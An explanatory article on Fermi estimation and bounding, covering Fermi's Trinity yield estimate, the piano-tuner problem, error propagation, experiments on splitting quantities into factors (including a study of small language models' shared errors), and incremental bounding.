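# Fermi estimation and bounding: how rough numerical reasoning is taught and where it misleads

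## What is a Fermi estimate, and what is a bound?

A Fermi estimate is a rough answer to a numerical question, built from general knowledge, usually by multiplying a few guessed factors. A bound is a value that the true answer does not fall below, or one that it does not rise above. Scientists use both to get a rough idea of a quantity before they measure it, and physics and engineering teachers set them as exercises. Fermi estimates are named after Enrico Fermi (1901–1954), the Italian physicist who led the team that built the first nuclear reactor. The story usually told about the name comes from the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

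### Fermi's scraps of paper

During the Trinity test, Fermi stood at the base camp, about ten miles from the bomb. The blast wave reached him after about 40 seconds, and he dropped small pieces of paper from about six feet before, during and after it passed. There was no wind, so he could see how far the blast alone moved them. In *My Observations During the Explosion at Trinity on July 16, 1945*, he put the shift at about 2½ metres and estimated that this matched the blast from ten thousand tons of TNT.

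The memo leaves out the calculation. Emilio Segrè, who watched the explosion with Fermi, wrote that Fermi had prepared a table of numbers beforehand (quoted in the blog post *Advent Calendar #17*, 2011). Another colleague, Edward Creutz, also mentioned a table, relating displacement to energy, in Argonne's collection of reminiscences, *Fermi facts, fables* (2002). So Fermi's famously quick answer depended a good deal on preparation.

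In *Fermi at Trinity*, Katz (2021) tried to reconstruct the missing steps. By the time the wave had travelled ten miles, it was about 500 metres thick and moving at the speed of sound, 340 metres per second. A shift of 2.5 metres during its passage implies that the air reached about 3.4 metres per second. Over a hemisphere 16 kilometres in radius, a wave of that strength carries about 1.5 kilotons of energy. Only about 0.15 of a bomb's energy is still in the blast at that distance, according to a formula in a 1944 Los Alamos report. Dividing 1.5 by 0.15 gives a yield of 10 kilotons.

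Nobody knows whether Fermi did it this way, but the reconstruction shows how much the answer depends on each factor. A numerical calculation from the same period gave a surviving fraction of about 0.016, which would have made the answer about 90 kilotons. The displacement matters even more, because the energy is proportional to its square. Katz points out that the official history of Los Alamos gives the shift as 2½ feet instead of 2½ metres. In his formula, that error would cut the answer about elevenfold, to less than 1 kiloton.

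Fermi's estimate of 10 kilotons was low. The laboratory's radiochemists first estimated about 18 kilotons from the debris, and the US government's official figure later became 21. In *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021) analysed thirteen samples of trinitite, the glass the fireball made from desert sand, and estimated 24.8 ± 2 kilotons. The usual measure of a rough estimate's accuracy is its *error ratio*, which is the estimate divided by the true value, or the reverse, whichever is at least 1. Fermi's error ratio is 2.1 against the official figure and 2.5 against the newer one.

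More recently, Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, found 9.1 ± 4.5 kilotons from the caesium and plutonium in four pieces of trinitite. That is close to Fermi's estimate, but they assign this energy to the plutonium core alone. The uranium around the core also fissioned, and they do not revise the official total of 21 kilotons.

*Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, calls Fermi's result impressive for a man whose only instrument was a blank piece of paper. That seems fair, though he also had his table and the laboratory's expectations to work from. The planners had designed most of their instruments for a release of between 10 and 50 kilotons.

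### The piano tuners of Chicago

The standard classroom example is the question of how many piano tuners there are in Chicago. The evidence linking it to Fermi is weaker than the evidence for the Trinity story. The earliest attribution found is "Fermi Questions", a letter that the physicist Philip Morrison published in the *American Journal of Physics* in 1963, nine years after Fermi's death. Hake quotes from it in *Street-Fighting Mathematics*, a post to a physics mailing list. In the quoted passage, Morrison describes Fermi's delight in thinking up such questions and gives the piano tuners as an example, along with how much a watch gains or loses on a mountain. He doesn't mention there a specific occasion when Fermi asked either question. Morrison knew Fermi at Los Alamos, so he is a good witness to the habit. But the story he told from his own memory, in the Argonne collection, is about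 a different question, how far their footsteps carried through a wooden building.

Later versions of the story add details. In NASA's *Fermi's Piano Tuner Problem*, Fermi puts the question to a class that stares back blankly. An Oregon State University homework sheet, which calls the story "fabled", has somebody put the question to Fermi instead. Outlook Business' *Upgrading Your Vision* stresses that the students had no Chicago yellow pages to hand. *Fermi Problem* (2011) reports that the answer compared reasonably well with the telephone directory, but gives no source. The piano tuner question is probably Fermi's, going by Morrison's account, but the classroom scene and the details about the directory are hearsay.

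Telegdi (2002), a junior colleague of Fermi's, recalled in *Enrico Fermi in America* that Fermi generally calculated on drafting sheets of two by three feet, rather than on the backs of envelopes, and kept all the factors.

The example itself runs as follows. Suppose Chicago has 1 million households and 1 in 20 has a piano. That makes 50,000 pianos. If each needs one tuning a year, there are 50,000 tunings to do. A tuner who manages four a day, five days a week, for fifty weeks gets through 1,000 a year. The work therefore supports about 50 tuners:

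1,000,000 × 1/20 × 1 ÷ 1,000 = 50

Other estimates use different factors and get different answers. Plus' *The art of guessing* (2014), from a Cambridge mathematics magazine, starts from 675,000 families and arrives at about 34 tuners. AAMT's *Piano tuners*, an Australian teaching page, starts from 750,000 families and assumes that one in five has a piano, which makes 150,000 pianos and, at 1,000 tunings per tuner, 150 tuners. The family counts differ by about a tenth, but the piano shares differ by a factor of four, so a better figure for the share of homes with a piano would improve the estimate most.

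We can't tell which answer is right without a count of the tuners. *Critique of Hirsch's citation index* (2014) gives an example with a known answer. Champaign County, Illinois, had 10 McDonald's restaurants for about 200,000 people. If restaurants scale with population, a country of 300 million should have 15,000. The actual number in 2012 was 14,157, so the estimate was too high by a factor of 1.06. The scaling assumption is not really correct, according to the paper, but data from a single typical county still produced a close estimate.

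### Bounding the same number

An estimate of 50 doesn't indicate how far off it might be. That requires bounds, and their reliability depends on the facts and assumptions used to set them.

A *hard bound* follows from a count, a conservation law or logic, so a value beyond it would contradict something known. The number of tuners living in Chicago cannot exceed the city's population, so 2.7 million is a hard upper bound. Somebody who can name three of them has a hard lower bound of 3. These bounds are safe but not very useful, because they are nearly six *orders of magnitude* apart. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and two numbers are within an order of magnitude if the larger is less than ten times the smaller, as with 10 and 21 kilotons.

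A *soft bound* is a limit that the estimator thinks the true value is unlikely to cross. One way to get soft bounds is to set every guessed factor to the most extreme value that seems believable. For the lower bound, if only 1 household in 50 has a piano, owners have it tuned every second year, and each tuner does eight pianos a day, or 2,000 a year, there are 10,000 tunings a year and 5 tuners. For the upper bound, if 1 household in 5 has a piano, owners have it tuned twice a year, and each tuner does only 800 tunings a year, there are 400,000 tunings a year and 500 tuners.

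The range from 5 to 500 is far narrower than the hard range, but the true number could fall outside it. The upper bound assumes that tuners work roughly full time, so a city with many people who tune a few pianos at weekends could exceed it. It also leaves out the pianos in schools, churches and concert halls. The lower bound still holds without those pianos, since they can only raise the number of tuners. Its main weakness is the guess that at least one home in fifty has a piano.

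Published soft bounds on this question disagree. Plus is "pretty sure" that the number of tuners is above 10 and below 100. NASA thinks its estimate is off by no more than a factor of 2 or 3, and rules out 1,500 tuners as well as 15, which Plus allows. *Back of an Envelope*, an essay in a University of Houston radio series, settles on about 130, which is above Plus's upper limit. All three chains of factors look sensible, and a reader who saw only one of the pages would have no reason to doubt its limits.

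Fermi's 10 kilotons is likewise a soft bound. Katz calls it a lower bound because part of the bomb's energy escaped as radiation and never pushed the paper. But it holds only if the assumed fraction of energy remaining in the blast was about right. With the mistaken value of 0.016, the supposed lower bound would have been 90 kilotons, several times the true yield.

We can learn little about a person from a single soft bound, but we can score a long run of them by the *hit rate*, the share of stated ranges that contain the true value. If 70 of 100 ranges contain the true value, the hit rate is 70%. *Calibration* is the agreement between the hit rate and the stated confidence. If the person claimed 90% confidence in each range, the hit rate is 20 percentage points too low. People usually state ranges that are too narrow.

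### Why ratios and not differences

Suppose the true number of tuners is 50, and one person guesses 5 while another guesses 500. Both are wrong by a factor of ten, so neither seems the better estimator. But the guess of 5 is off by only 45, while the guess of 500 is off by 450. Scoring by differences would therefore reward people for guessing low, since a guess at a positive quantity can be too low by at most that quantity but too high by any amount.

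The difference between an estimate and the true value also means little unless you know how large the true value is. The McDonald's estimate was excellent even though it was off by 843 restaurants, but an estimate of the number of piano tuners would be worthless with the same error.

The third reason is that Fermi estimates multiply factors, so their errors multiply too. Doubling the assumed share of homes with a piano doubles the estimated number of tuners, whatever the other factors are. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal ratios, those errors add.

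The same reasoning applies to choosing a middle value. The ordinary average of 5 and 500 is about 252, which is half the upper bound but fifty times the lower one. The *geometric mean*, the square root of the product, is √(5 × 500) = 50, which is ten times the lower bound and a tenth of the upper. When an estimator has only two bounds, and neither seems more secure than the other, the geometric mean is the natural single guess.

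### Splitting, bounding and checking

Fermi estimation involves at least three skills, and someone may be good at one and poor at another.

Splitting, or *decomposition*, replaces a question an estimator cannot answer with several that can be answered roughly. It produces a number where there was none and shows which factor most needs looking up. It improves on a single direct guess only under some conditions. A good final figure also does not prove that the factors were good, as the trinitite studies show. In the 1990s two teams worked out Trinity's yield from the caesium in the glass. They assumed that the debris had spread over 3.8 square kilometres and that every hundred fissions had put about 6.4 atoms of caesium-137 within reach of the glass. Norman and colleagues now put the area at about 0.35 square kilometres and the caesium at about 0.7 atoms. Either correction alone would change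 the estimated yield roughly tenfold, but they act in opposite directions and nearly cancel.

Bounding is a way to find out how wrong a number could be, and often it shows that the error would not change a decision. The University of Houston essay gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit, whose decision is the same whether tobacco kills three million or five million people a year. Naturalists judging whether a species is in danger often need to know only whether there are hundreds of animals or thousands. The essay adds that someone buying uniforms for a football team does need an exact count of the players. Katz observes that a lower bound of 10 kilotons was enough to declare the Trinity test a success.

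A range is precise enough for a decision if all of it lies on the same side of the point at which the decision would change. A shop for piano-tuning tools that needs 2,000 local customers to survive will fail in a city with an estimated 5 to 500 tuners, and a better estimate would not change that conclusion. If the shop needs only 100 customers, the same range doesn't show whether it would survive, and the owner should count the tuners. Biologists use rough estimates in a similar way to choose among experiments. *Fermi calculations enable quick downselection of target genes and process optimization* recommends them for directing effort towards the changes likely to have the largest effects.

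Checking means taking a number that somebody has supplied and seeing whether it is compatible with other known facts. Engineering students who used slide rules had to do this constantly, because they had to work out for themselves whether an answer was 61 or 6,100. A failed check is informative only if the gap between the number and the rough estimate is larger than the estimate's expected error. Telegdi recalled that Fermi once built a simple statistical model of particle collisions as a guideline, and resented it when people treated departures from its rough predictions as serious objections.

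A figure can pass a bounding check and still be wrong. *Ten quick tips for getting the most scientific value* describes a traveller who wants to fly from Toronto to Sydney, Australia, and finds a flight of 2.5 hours. The distance is more than 10,000 kilometres and airliners fly at less than 1,000 kilometres per hour, so the journey must take at least 10 hours. The ticket is for Sydney, Nova Scotia. An advertised time of 12 hours would have passed the same check but still been wrong, because the real distance is about 15,500 kilometres.

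## Does breaking a quantity into factors give better estimates?

Splitting a quantity into factors improves an estimate when the factors are much easier to guess than the whole. In experiments, it has helped most with very large, unfamiliar numbers, such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. When people could already make a fair *direct estimate* (a single guess at the whole quantity), splitting often helped little, and on one question it made the typical error almost ten times larger.

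### How errors in the factors combine

Errors in the factors add on a logarithmic scale, so the error in the product depends on how much they cancel. If someone estimates one factor at twice its true value and another at half, the product is still correct.

A short formula gives the typical result. Let n be the number of factors and s the spread (standard deviation) of the error in each one, on the logarithmic scale. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two factors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of a sum is the square of its spread. Each factor contributes s² to it, and each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of factors contributes 2rs². Adding these up and taking the square root gives the spread of the product:

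s × √(n(1 + (n − 1)r))

If an estimate multiplies five factors, each typically off by a factor of 2, the error in the product depends on the correlation r between their errors. If the errors are independent (r = 0), the spread on the logarithmic scale grows by √5, or about 2.24, so the product is typically off by a factor of 2^2.24, or about 4.7. If r is 0.5, the spread grows by √15, or about 3.87, and the typical error is a factor of about 15. If all five errors move together (r = 1), the typical error is a factor of 2^5, or 32. "Typically" here means one standard deviation, so if the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of estimates will be at least that close. A product of best guesses doesn't show this spread, which matters when a decision depends on the extremes.

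The errors in a Fermi estimate cancel only partly, though people usually defend the method by saying that they cancel. When the errors are independent, cancelling reduces the combined error from 32 to 4.7, which is still more than twice the error in any single factor.

Errors are correlated when one mistaken belief affects several factors. An estimator who overestimates how musical Chicago is will probably set both the share of homes with a piano and the number of tunings a year too high. The review *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to correlated errors. Errors can also offset one another, as the two mistakes in the trinitite studies did, but an estimator can't count on it.

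The formula covers errors that scatter around the right answer. Errors that consistently go in one direction compound without cancelling. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, give the example of two factors that are each 20% too high, making their product 44% too high. Five such factors would make it about 150% too high.

### What splitting has to beat

Let d be the spread of direct estimates on the same scale. Splitting gives the smaller spread if

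s × √(n(1 + (n − 1)r)) < d

Dividing both sides by the square root gives the largest error that each factor can have before splitting stops being worthwhile. For five factors, the limits are:

| Typical error of a direct estimate | Limit per factor, independent errors | Limit per factor, r = 0.5 | Limit per factor, errors move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 1.36 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| Factor of 10 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
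| Factor of 100 | 7.8 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

If a direct guess would be off by a factor of 100, multiplying five estimated factors will do about as well even when each is off by a factor of nearly 8, provided the errors are independent. But if the direct guess would be off by only a factor of 2, each factor has to be known to within about 36% for the product to match it, and more closely still if the errors tend to go in the same direction.

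Using more factors doesn't in itself improve an estimate. If each factor is off by a factor of 2 and the errors are independent, the estimate is typically off by a factor of 3.3 with three factors and 4.7 with five. Splitting a factor further is therefore worthwhile only if the new factors are much easier to guess than the one they replace. Looking a factor up is a more reliable way to improve the estimate. If one of the five factors is known exactly, the typical error falls from 4.7 to 4 when the errors are independent, and from 15 to 9 when the correlation between them (r) is 0.5.

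The factors in a real estimate are rarely equally uncertain. If one of five is typically off by a factor of 10 and the others by a factor of 1.5, with independent errors, the product is typically off by a factor of about 11.5. Nearly all of that error comes from the one bad factor, so refining the other four would barely improve the estimate.

A comparison of direct and factored estimates should account for any bias in either method. On a logarithmic scale, an estimate's mean squared error is its bias squared plus its variance, and the bias of a product is the sum of the biases of its factors. Factoring can therefore be more accurate than direct estimation, even if its estimates vary more, when nearly everyone's direct guess is far too low.

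### Students and ready-made factors

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) tested breaking quantities into factors with 151 students at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. Half of each class, chosen at random, estimated three or five quantities directly. The other half answered questions about the factors, and the researchers combined their answers.

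For example, the students estimated the number of packs of Polaroid colour film used in the United States in 1970 from six factors: the population, the average family size, the percentage of families with a camera, the percentage of those families with a Polaroid, the number of packs each Polaroid owner used and the percentage of the film that was colour. They estimated the number of families in the country from just two factors, the population and the average family size.

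The table gives the median error ratios for the three groups of students, with the direct estimate first and the split estimate second. Group I answered only three of the questions.

| Quantity | True value | Group I | Group II | Group III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US families | 57 million | – | 1.3 → 1.3 | 1.4 → 1.2 |
| High-school dropouts in a year | 2.69 million | 5.3 → 2.2 | 5.4 → 2.3 | 5.9 → 6.0 |
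| Packs of Polaroid colour film | 51 million | 21.1 → 2.1 | 10.2 → 7.0 | 5.1 → 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco | 1.8 billion | 103.2 → 2.1 | 18.0 → 7.4 | 9.0 → 5.7 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 66.5 million | – | 831.3 → 147.8 | 351.0 → 184.7 |

Splitting gave better estimates in eleven of the thirteen comparisons, tied in one and did very slightly worse in one. Nine of the differences were statistically significant. Splitting also prevented many of the largest errors. For tobacco, 64% of the direct estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones. Cash prizes for accuracy, which only Group II could win, made no clear difference.

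The size of the gain is less certain. Each version of a question went to only about 25 students in a group, and the results vary a lot. The median direct estimate of tobacco production was off by a factor of 103 in one group and 9 in another. Students generally gained most on the questions they knew least about, but even there splitting did not always give a usable answer. One such question asked for the total number of handwritten postcards sent to a contest that was open to Philadelphia's high schools and set no limit on entries (the journal misprinted the total as 66.5 billion). The split estimates were still off by a factor of more than 100, probably because students had to estimate how many cards the average entrant wrote, which is about as hard to guess as the total.

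Two of the researchers and another professor had chosen the factors in advance, without knowing the answers. They looked for factors that people would know something about, and used percentages where they could, since a percentage can't exceed 100. So the experiment tested whether students could estimate sensible factors they were given, but a Fermi estimate also requires choosing the factors. In a small side test, 11 students who chose their own factors for two problems did worse on both than 11 who were given them, though the differences were not significant.

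Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, later trained people to break quantities into factors themselves to check an answer they had been given. People could learn to construct complete and useful breakdowns, but wrong facts in them could still seriously bias the result.

### Large numbers and familiar ones

In *Structuring Knowledge Retrieval* (1988), MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found that splitting improved accuracy on average, across 16 similar questions. When MacGregor and Armstrong sorted these questions, they found that splitting helped on some and hurt on others. Six questions, including the numbers of imported cars and cigarettes, had answers of more than seven digits and drew widely varying guesses. Splitting cut their typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0. Five others, including the numbers of physicians and marriages,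 had smaller answers and drew guesses that were close together. Splitting raised their typical error ratio from 1.8 to 2.3. The remaining five fitted neither description.

These figures are for pooled answers, the geometric mean of everyone's estimates. Pooling largely cancels random errors, so a pooled direct estimate that is off by a factor of 99 means that most people were wrong in the same direction.

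MacGregor and Armstrong then ran their own experiment with 280 people who had answered advertisements in the University of Oregon's student newspaper. They randomly assigned people to estimate a quantity directly or to estimate the parts of a ready-made split, and collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. The next table shows the geometric mean of the error ratios of individual answers. In the last column, a figure above 1 means that splitting helped.

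| Quantity | True value | Direct | Split | Direct ÷ split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.3 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 0.9 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | 0.1 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 0.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.54 million | 33.88 | 1.70 | 19.9 |
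| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.3 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50.2 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown per year, worldwide | 4.24 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.6 |

MacGregor and Armstrong report an approximately twentyfold improvement for the six large quantities, but this figure is misleading. They subtracted one error ratio from the other for each question and took the median difference, which was 19.78. On the wheat question, the error ratio fell from 45.71 to 6.92, an improvement of 38.79 by their method, although the error became only 6.6 times smaller. Dividing the ratios suits these errors better because they multiply, and it gives a smaller but still substantial improvement, typically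 three- to fivefold depending on the kind of average used.

The gains are also uneven. Splitting clearly helped with the area of the United States, car accidents and wheat, but the differences for shoes, trousers and *TV Guide* were small enough to be due to chance. Among the four small quantities, splitting clearly helped with the coin and clearly hurt with Argentine immigration, while the results for presidents and bank failures could also be due to chance. The evidence that splitting worsens estimates of small quantities therefore depends heavily on the immigration question.

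Splitting a quantity into factors didn't make people more likely to get very close to the answer. About 9% of the split estimates were within 10% of the true value, compared with 11% of the direct ones. People had expected 33% of their split estimates and 39% of their direct ones to be that close. Splitting made them a little less overconfident, but its main benefit was fewer enormous errors.

### Why the immigration estimate went wrong

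About 2,800 Argentines a year moved to the United States. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from about 2,000 to 20,000, a range that was rather high but included the true figure. The middle half of the estimates made by splitting the quantity into factors ran from about 4,000 to 550,000, entirely above the true figure. Splitting more than doubled the spread on the logarithmic scale and added a strong upward bias.

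The decomposition started from the population of the United States, which people estimated less accurately than MacGregor and Armstrong had expected. The median guess was off by a factor of almost 2. This accounts for only a small part of an error ratio of 46.77, so most of the error must come from the remaining factors. Together they had to reduce some 250 million people to 2,800, which means dividing by about 90,000. Few people have an intuition for a share that small. Someone who guesses one person in 1,000 gets 250,000 immigrants and can't tell from the arithmetic that the answer is far too high.

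MacGregor and Armstrong report that guesses at each part varied as widely as guesses at the whole, and that the errors were not independent, so the condition for splitting was not met. People had a rough sense that immigration from Argentina was in the thousands, and splitting the estimate replaced that with numbers they knew no more about.

On all four questions where splitting the quantity into factors raised the error, the middle half of the direct guesses already contained the true value. On four of the six where splitting lowered the error, the middle half of the direct guesses was entirely too low. For car accidents, it ran from 100,000 to about 1.5 million, when the true number was 24.1 million. The split estimates ran from 1.2 million to 63 million.

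Splitting the wheat question into parts improved the estimates in another way, by reducing their spread. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from 15 million bushels to 30 billion, a factor of about 2,000. Splitting narrowed that to a factor of about 8, because people could estimate the parts sensibly even though they had no settled idea of the total.

This suggests that the number of digits matters mainly because people tend to guess too low when a number is huge and unfamiliar. The digit count alone is a poor guide because it depends on the unit. MacGregor and Armstrong note that the distance from New York to San Francisco has more digits in inches than in miles, though changing the unit doesn't change how much people know about the distance.

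One proposed procedure helps forecasters decide when to split a quantity into factors. The forecaster first checks that people feel unsure about the quantity, then collects guesses from about 20 of them. If the top quarter of the guesses average seven digits or more, splitting is worth considering. The forecaster then compares how much people's estimates vary with and without splitting, and uses the direct estimates if those vary less.

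The last step has a serious weakness, because people can agree on a wrong answer. Direct guesses at the number of car accidents varied less than estimates built from factors, so the rule would have favoured the direct guesses, even though their error was fifty times larger. A forecaster who knows the true values of a few similar quantities could check for a shared bias by seeing whether people's guesses at those are too low.

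### Splitting as a group

The people in these experiments worked alone, mostly with factors chosen for them. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, studied groups that had to find their own factors. The participants, all residents of Argentina, first answered eight questions alone. They then discussed four of the questions in online chatrooms, for up to five minutes each, and answered all eight alone again.

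The eight questions listed in Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' preprint include the number of goals at the 2014 World Cup (171) and the length of line A of the Buenos Aires underground in metres (10,800). No answer exceeds 10,800, partly because the question about South America's population asked for the answer in millions. Under MacGregor and Armstrong's digit rule, none of the eight would have been a candidate for splitting into factors.

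The three studies made different comparisons. In the table, d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500, in 125 groups of four | Groups that split more or less of their own accord | Correlation between splitting and error: −0.20 (−0.31 to −0.10) |
| 2 | 240, in 60 groups of four | Groups told to split against groups told to pool their guesses | Lower error with splitting, d = 0.26 (−0.09 to 0.61) |
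| 3 | 80 in 20 groups of four, and 80 alone | People who split in a group against people who split alone | Lower final error after group work, d = 0.26 (0.07 to 0.44) |

In Study 1, ten raters read each conversation and scored how much the group had split the problem into parts and how much it had combined its members' first guesses. Groups mostly did one or the other. Groups that split the problem more tended to have smaller errors, but the correlation was only −0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. The groups that split the problem had started out no more accurate than the rest, so better first guesses don't explain the result. They might have differed in other ways, such as knowing enough about the subject to have something to discuss.

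Study 2 deals with that problem by assigning the method at random. Each group watched a short video with instructions. Half were to break the question into smaller estimates, and the other half were to share their first guesses and combine them however they liked. The splitting groups did somewhat better, by 0.26 standard deviations. If errors followed a bell curve, a splitting group would beat a pooling group about 57% of the time.

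The evidence for even this modest gain is not strong. A rank-based test gave a p-value of 0.039, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but the confidence interval for d includes zero. The test also treats 129 conversations as independent, although they came from at most 60 groups. The error comparison covers only 69 of the 89 pooling conversations that raters scored and 60 of the 90 splitting ones. Some of the missing groups may not have agreed on an answer. But the researchers also excluded answers far from the median of people's first guesses, and if that removed more answers from the splitting groups, the comparison would leave out some of their worst errors.

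Study 2 also had no groups that discussed the questions without instructions. It compares splitting with pooling guesses, so it doesn't show how much better a group will do if told to split a problem than if left to discuss it in its own way.

Study 3 tested whether splitting a quantity into factors works better in groups. All participants were told to split, and those working alone typed their reasoning into an empty chatroom. On the questions they worked through, people in groups reduced their errors more than people working alone (d = 0.58, interval 0.39 to 0.78), which is good evidence for discussing the factors with other people. People working alone also improved, and by more on those questions than on the ones they had merely answered twice. But they had spent longer on the questions they worked through, and nobody spent the same time thinking without splitting, so the study is weak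 evidence for splitting itself.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues suggest that group members catch one another's mistakes. Phrases such as "too much" and "too little" appeared more often in groups, and people whose conversations contained more of them made smaller errors afterwards. The correlation was weak, at −0.18. A simpler explanation is that each group member heard what three other people knew.

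Corrections don't always help. In one conversation from Study 1, a group estimated the number of steps inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk. They compared it to a building of 20 floors with 10 steps each, for a total of 200. Somebody objected that 15 steps a floor was more likely, which makes 300, and the group settled on 250. The true number is 206, so their first estimate was nearly right.

In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024) tested what they call a Fermian strategy, in which people estimated a property of an animal by comparison, thinking of two similar animals. They had no factors to multiply, so the results provide little evidence about whether breaking a quantity into factors improves estimates.

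### Errors that everyone shares

Averaging several people's estimates is the other common way to reduce error, and the same arithmetic limits it. If N estimators have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is only as good as that of

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimators. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand people are worth less than two independent ones. This correlation is between different estimators answering the same question, whereas r was between different factors in one estimate.

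In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) analyzed 2.51 million answers from 15 small language models to 529 Fermi questions. Each model answered each question about 350 times, so the researchers could separate the error common to all its answers to a question from the error that varied between answers. For the typical model, the common error made up 90.6% of the variance.

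By the formula, 30 answers from such a model are worth 1.10 independent ones. In practice, averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if the errors on each question had been independent and unbiased. Using different models helps only a little more. Their errors had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers from 30 different models are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

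All 15 models guessed too high on small quantities and too low on large ones, with the crossover at about 2 million. People in the American experiments also guessed too low on many of the large quantities. This tendency to guess too close to the middle explained only about a sixth of the models' shared error. The rest was specific to individual questions and may have come from similar training text or from something misleading in the questions.

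Three rounds of debate between copies of a model reduced their disagreement by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged, so their agreement was a poor sign of accuracy.

Splitting a quantity into factors can in principle reduce errors that averaging can't, because it changes the source of the error. Thousands more direct guesses at the number of car accidents would still have averaged far too low, but estimating the factors let people avoid relying on their poor sense of the total. Splitting can also make estimates worse. When Fortuna and Bertalanič also had models list factors for a computer to multiply, the average error grew by 0.54 of an order of magnitude, a factor of about 3.5, and the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. They blame the choice of factors, since the multiplication was correct. Giving each model a template for splitting the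 problem seemed to help slightly, but the gain was not significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

These models were small and had their reasoning modes switched off, so the percentages probably don't apply to the leading models of 2026. The formula applies to any group of estimators, including people.

*Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* recommends splitting the same quantity in more than one way and combining the results. This is sensible if the splits rely on different facts. For instance, one could estimate the number of piano tuners in Chicago from the number of homes with pianos, or by taking the number of tuners in a smaller town and scaling it up by population. But if both calculations use the same wrong figure for Chicago's population, averaging them will not remove that error.

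## How do you close in on a number from above and below?

In *incremental bounding*, an estimator starts with one value that is absurdly low and another that is absurdly high, then moves each inwards for as long as they are sure the true value lies between them. The method is useful for questions that don't split into factors anybody can guess, such as Argentine immigration to the United States, and it gives a range as well as a single figure. But the range reflects only what the estimator already believed, and every step inwards risks excluding the true value.

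### The procedure

The blogger drmaciver, in *How to pick a number for any purpose*, uses roughly these steps:

1. Choose a number that is obviously too low and one that is obviously too high.
2. Pick a value somewhere between them, and ask whether the true number could plausibly be higher than that, and whether it could plausibly be lower.
3. If it couldn't plausibly be higher, make the value the new upper bound. If it couldn't plausibly be lower, make it the new lower bound.
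4. If the answer is "maybe" both ways, leave the bounds alone and try values closer to the ends.
5. Stop when values near both ends also draw a "maybe".
6. Choose a single value from the range, according to which kind of error would cost more.

The test values can be round numbers instead of exact midpoints. Most people can judge whether a country has more than 10 or 15 million people more easily than whether it has more than 12.5 million. When the range covers several orders of magnitude, the geometric mean is a better starting point than the ordinary average. Between 1,000 and 10 million, that means trying 100,000 first instead of about 5 million.

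If the number might lie beyond a tighter bound, that is a reason to keep the current one. People are tempted to tighten it anyway because a narrow range looks like a better answer.

### Guessing the population of Paraguay

To demonstrate the method, drmaciver estimated the population of Paraguay and wrote down each step before looking up the answer. The blogger didn't know where Paraguay was and was only about 80% sure it was a country.

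| Value tested | Judgement | Range afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | A familiar name, so not tiny; an unfamiliar place, so smaller than the UK | 100,000 to 50 million |
| 25 million | Higher than expected | 100,000 to 25 million |
| 15 million | Probably fewer, but perhaps not many fewer | 100,000 to 15 million |
| 1 million | Probably more, but not certainly if it is a city | No change |
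| 500,000 | Fewer is unlikely but possible | No change |
| *After looking up what Paraguay is: a landlocked country in South America* | | |
| 5 million | Fewer would make it a small country, but not impossibly small | No change |
| 3 million | Fewer is very doubtful | 3 million to 15 million |
| 25 million | The old limit of 15 million now looks too low | 3 million to 25 million |

The true figure was 7.133 million, which is inside the range at every stage.

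After drmaciver learned what Paraguay is, the gap between the bounds grew from 14.9 million people to 22 million, but the upper bound fell from 150 times the lower one to about 8 times. The upper bound itself rose because drmaciver realised that the old figure of 15 million had rested partly on a picture of Paraguay as a small island. Widening a bound is the right response to a discovery like that, even though the population turned out to be below the old limit.

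At first drmaciver took the ordinary average of each pair of bounds, rounding the first to 8 million. Readers then suggested the geometric mean, which helped with one range and not the other:

| Range | Ordinary average | Error ratio | Geometric mean | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 15 million | 7.6 million | 1.1 | 1.2 million | 5.8 |
| 3 million to 25 million | 14 million | 2.0 | 8.7 million | 1.2 |

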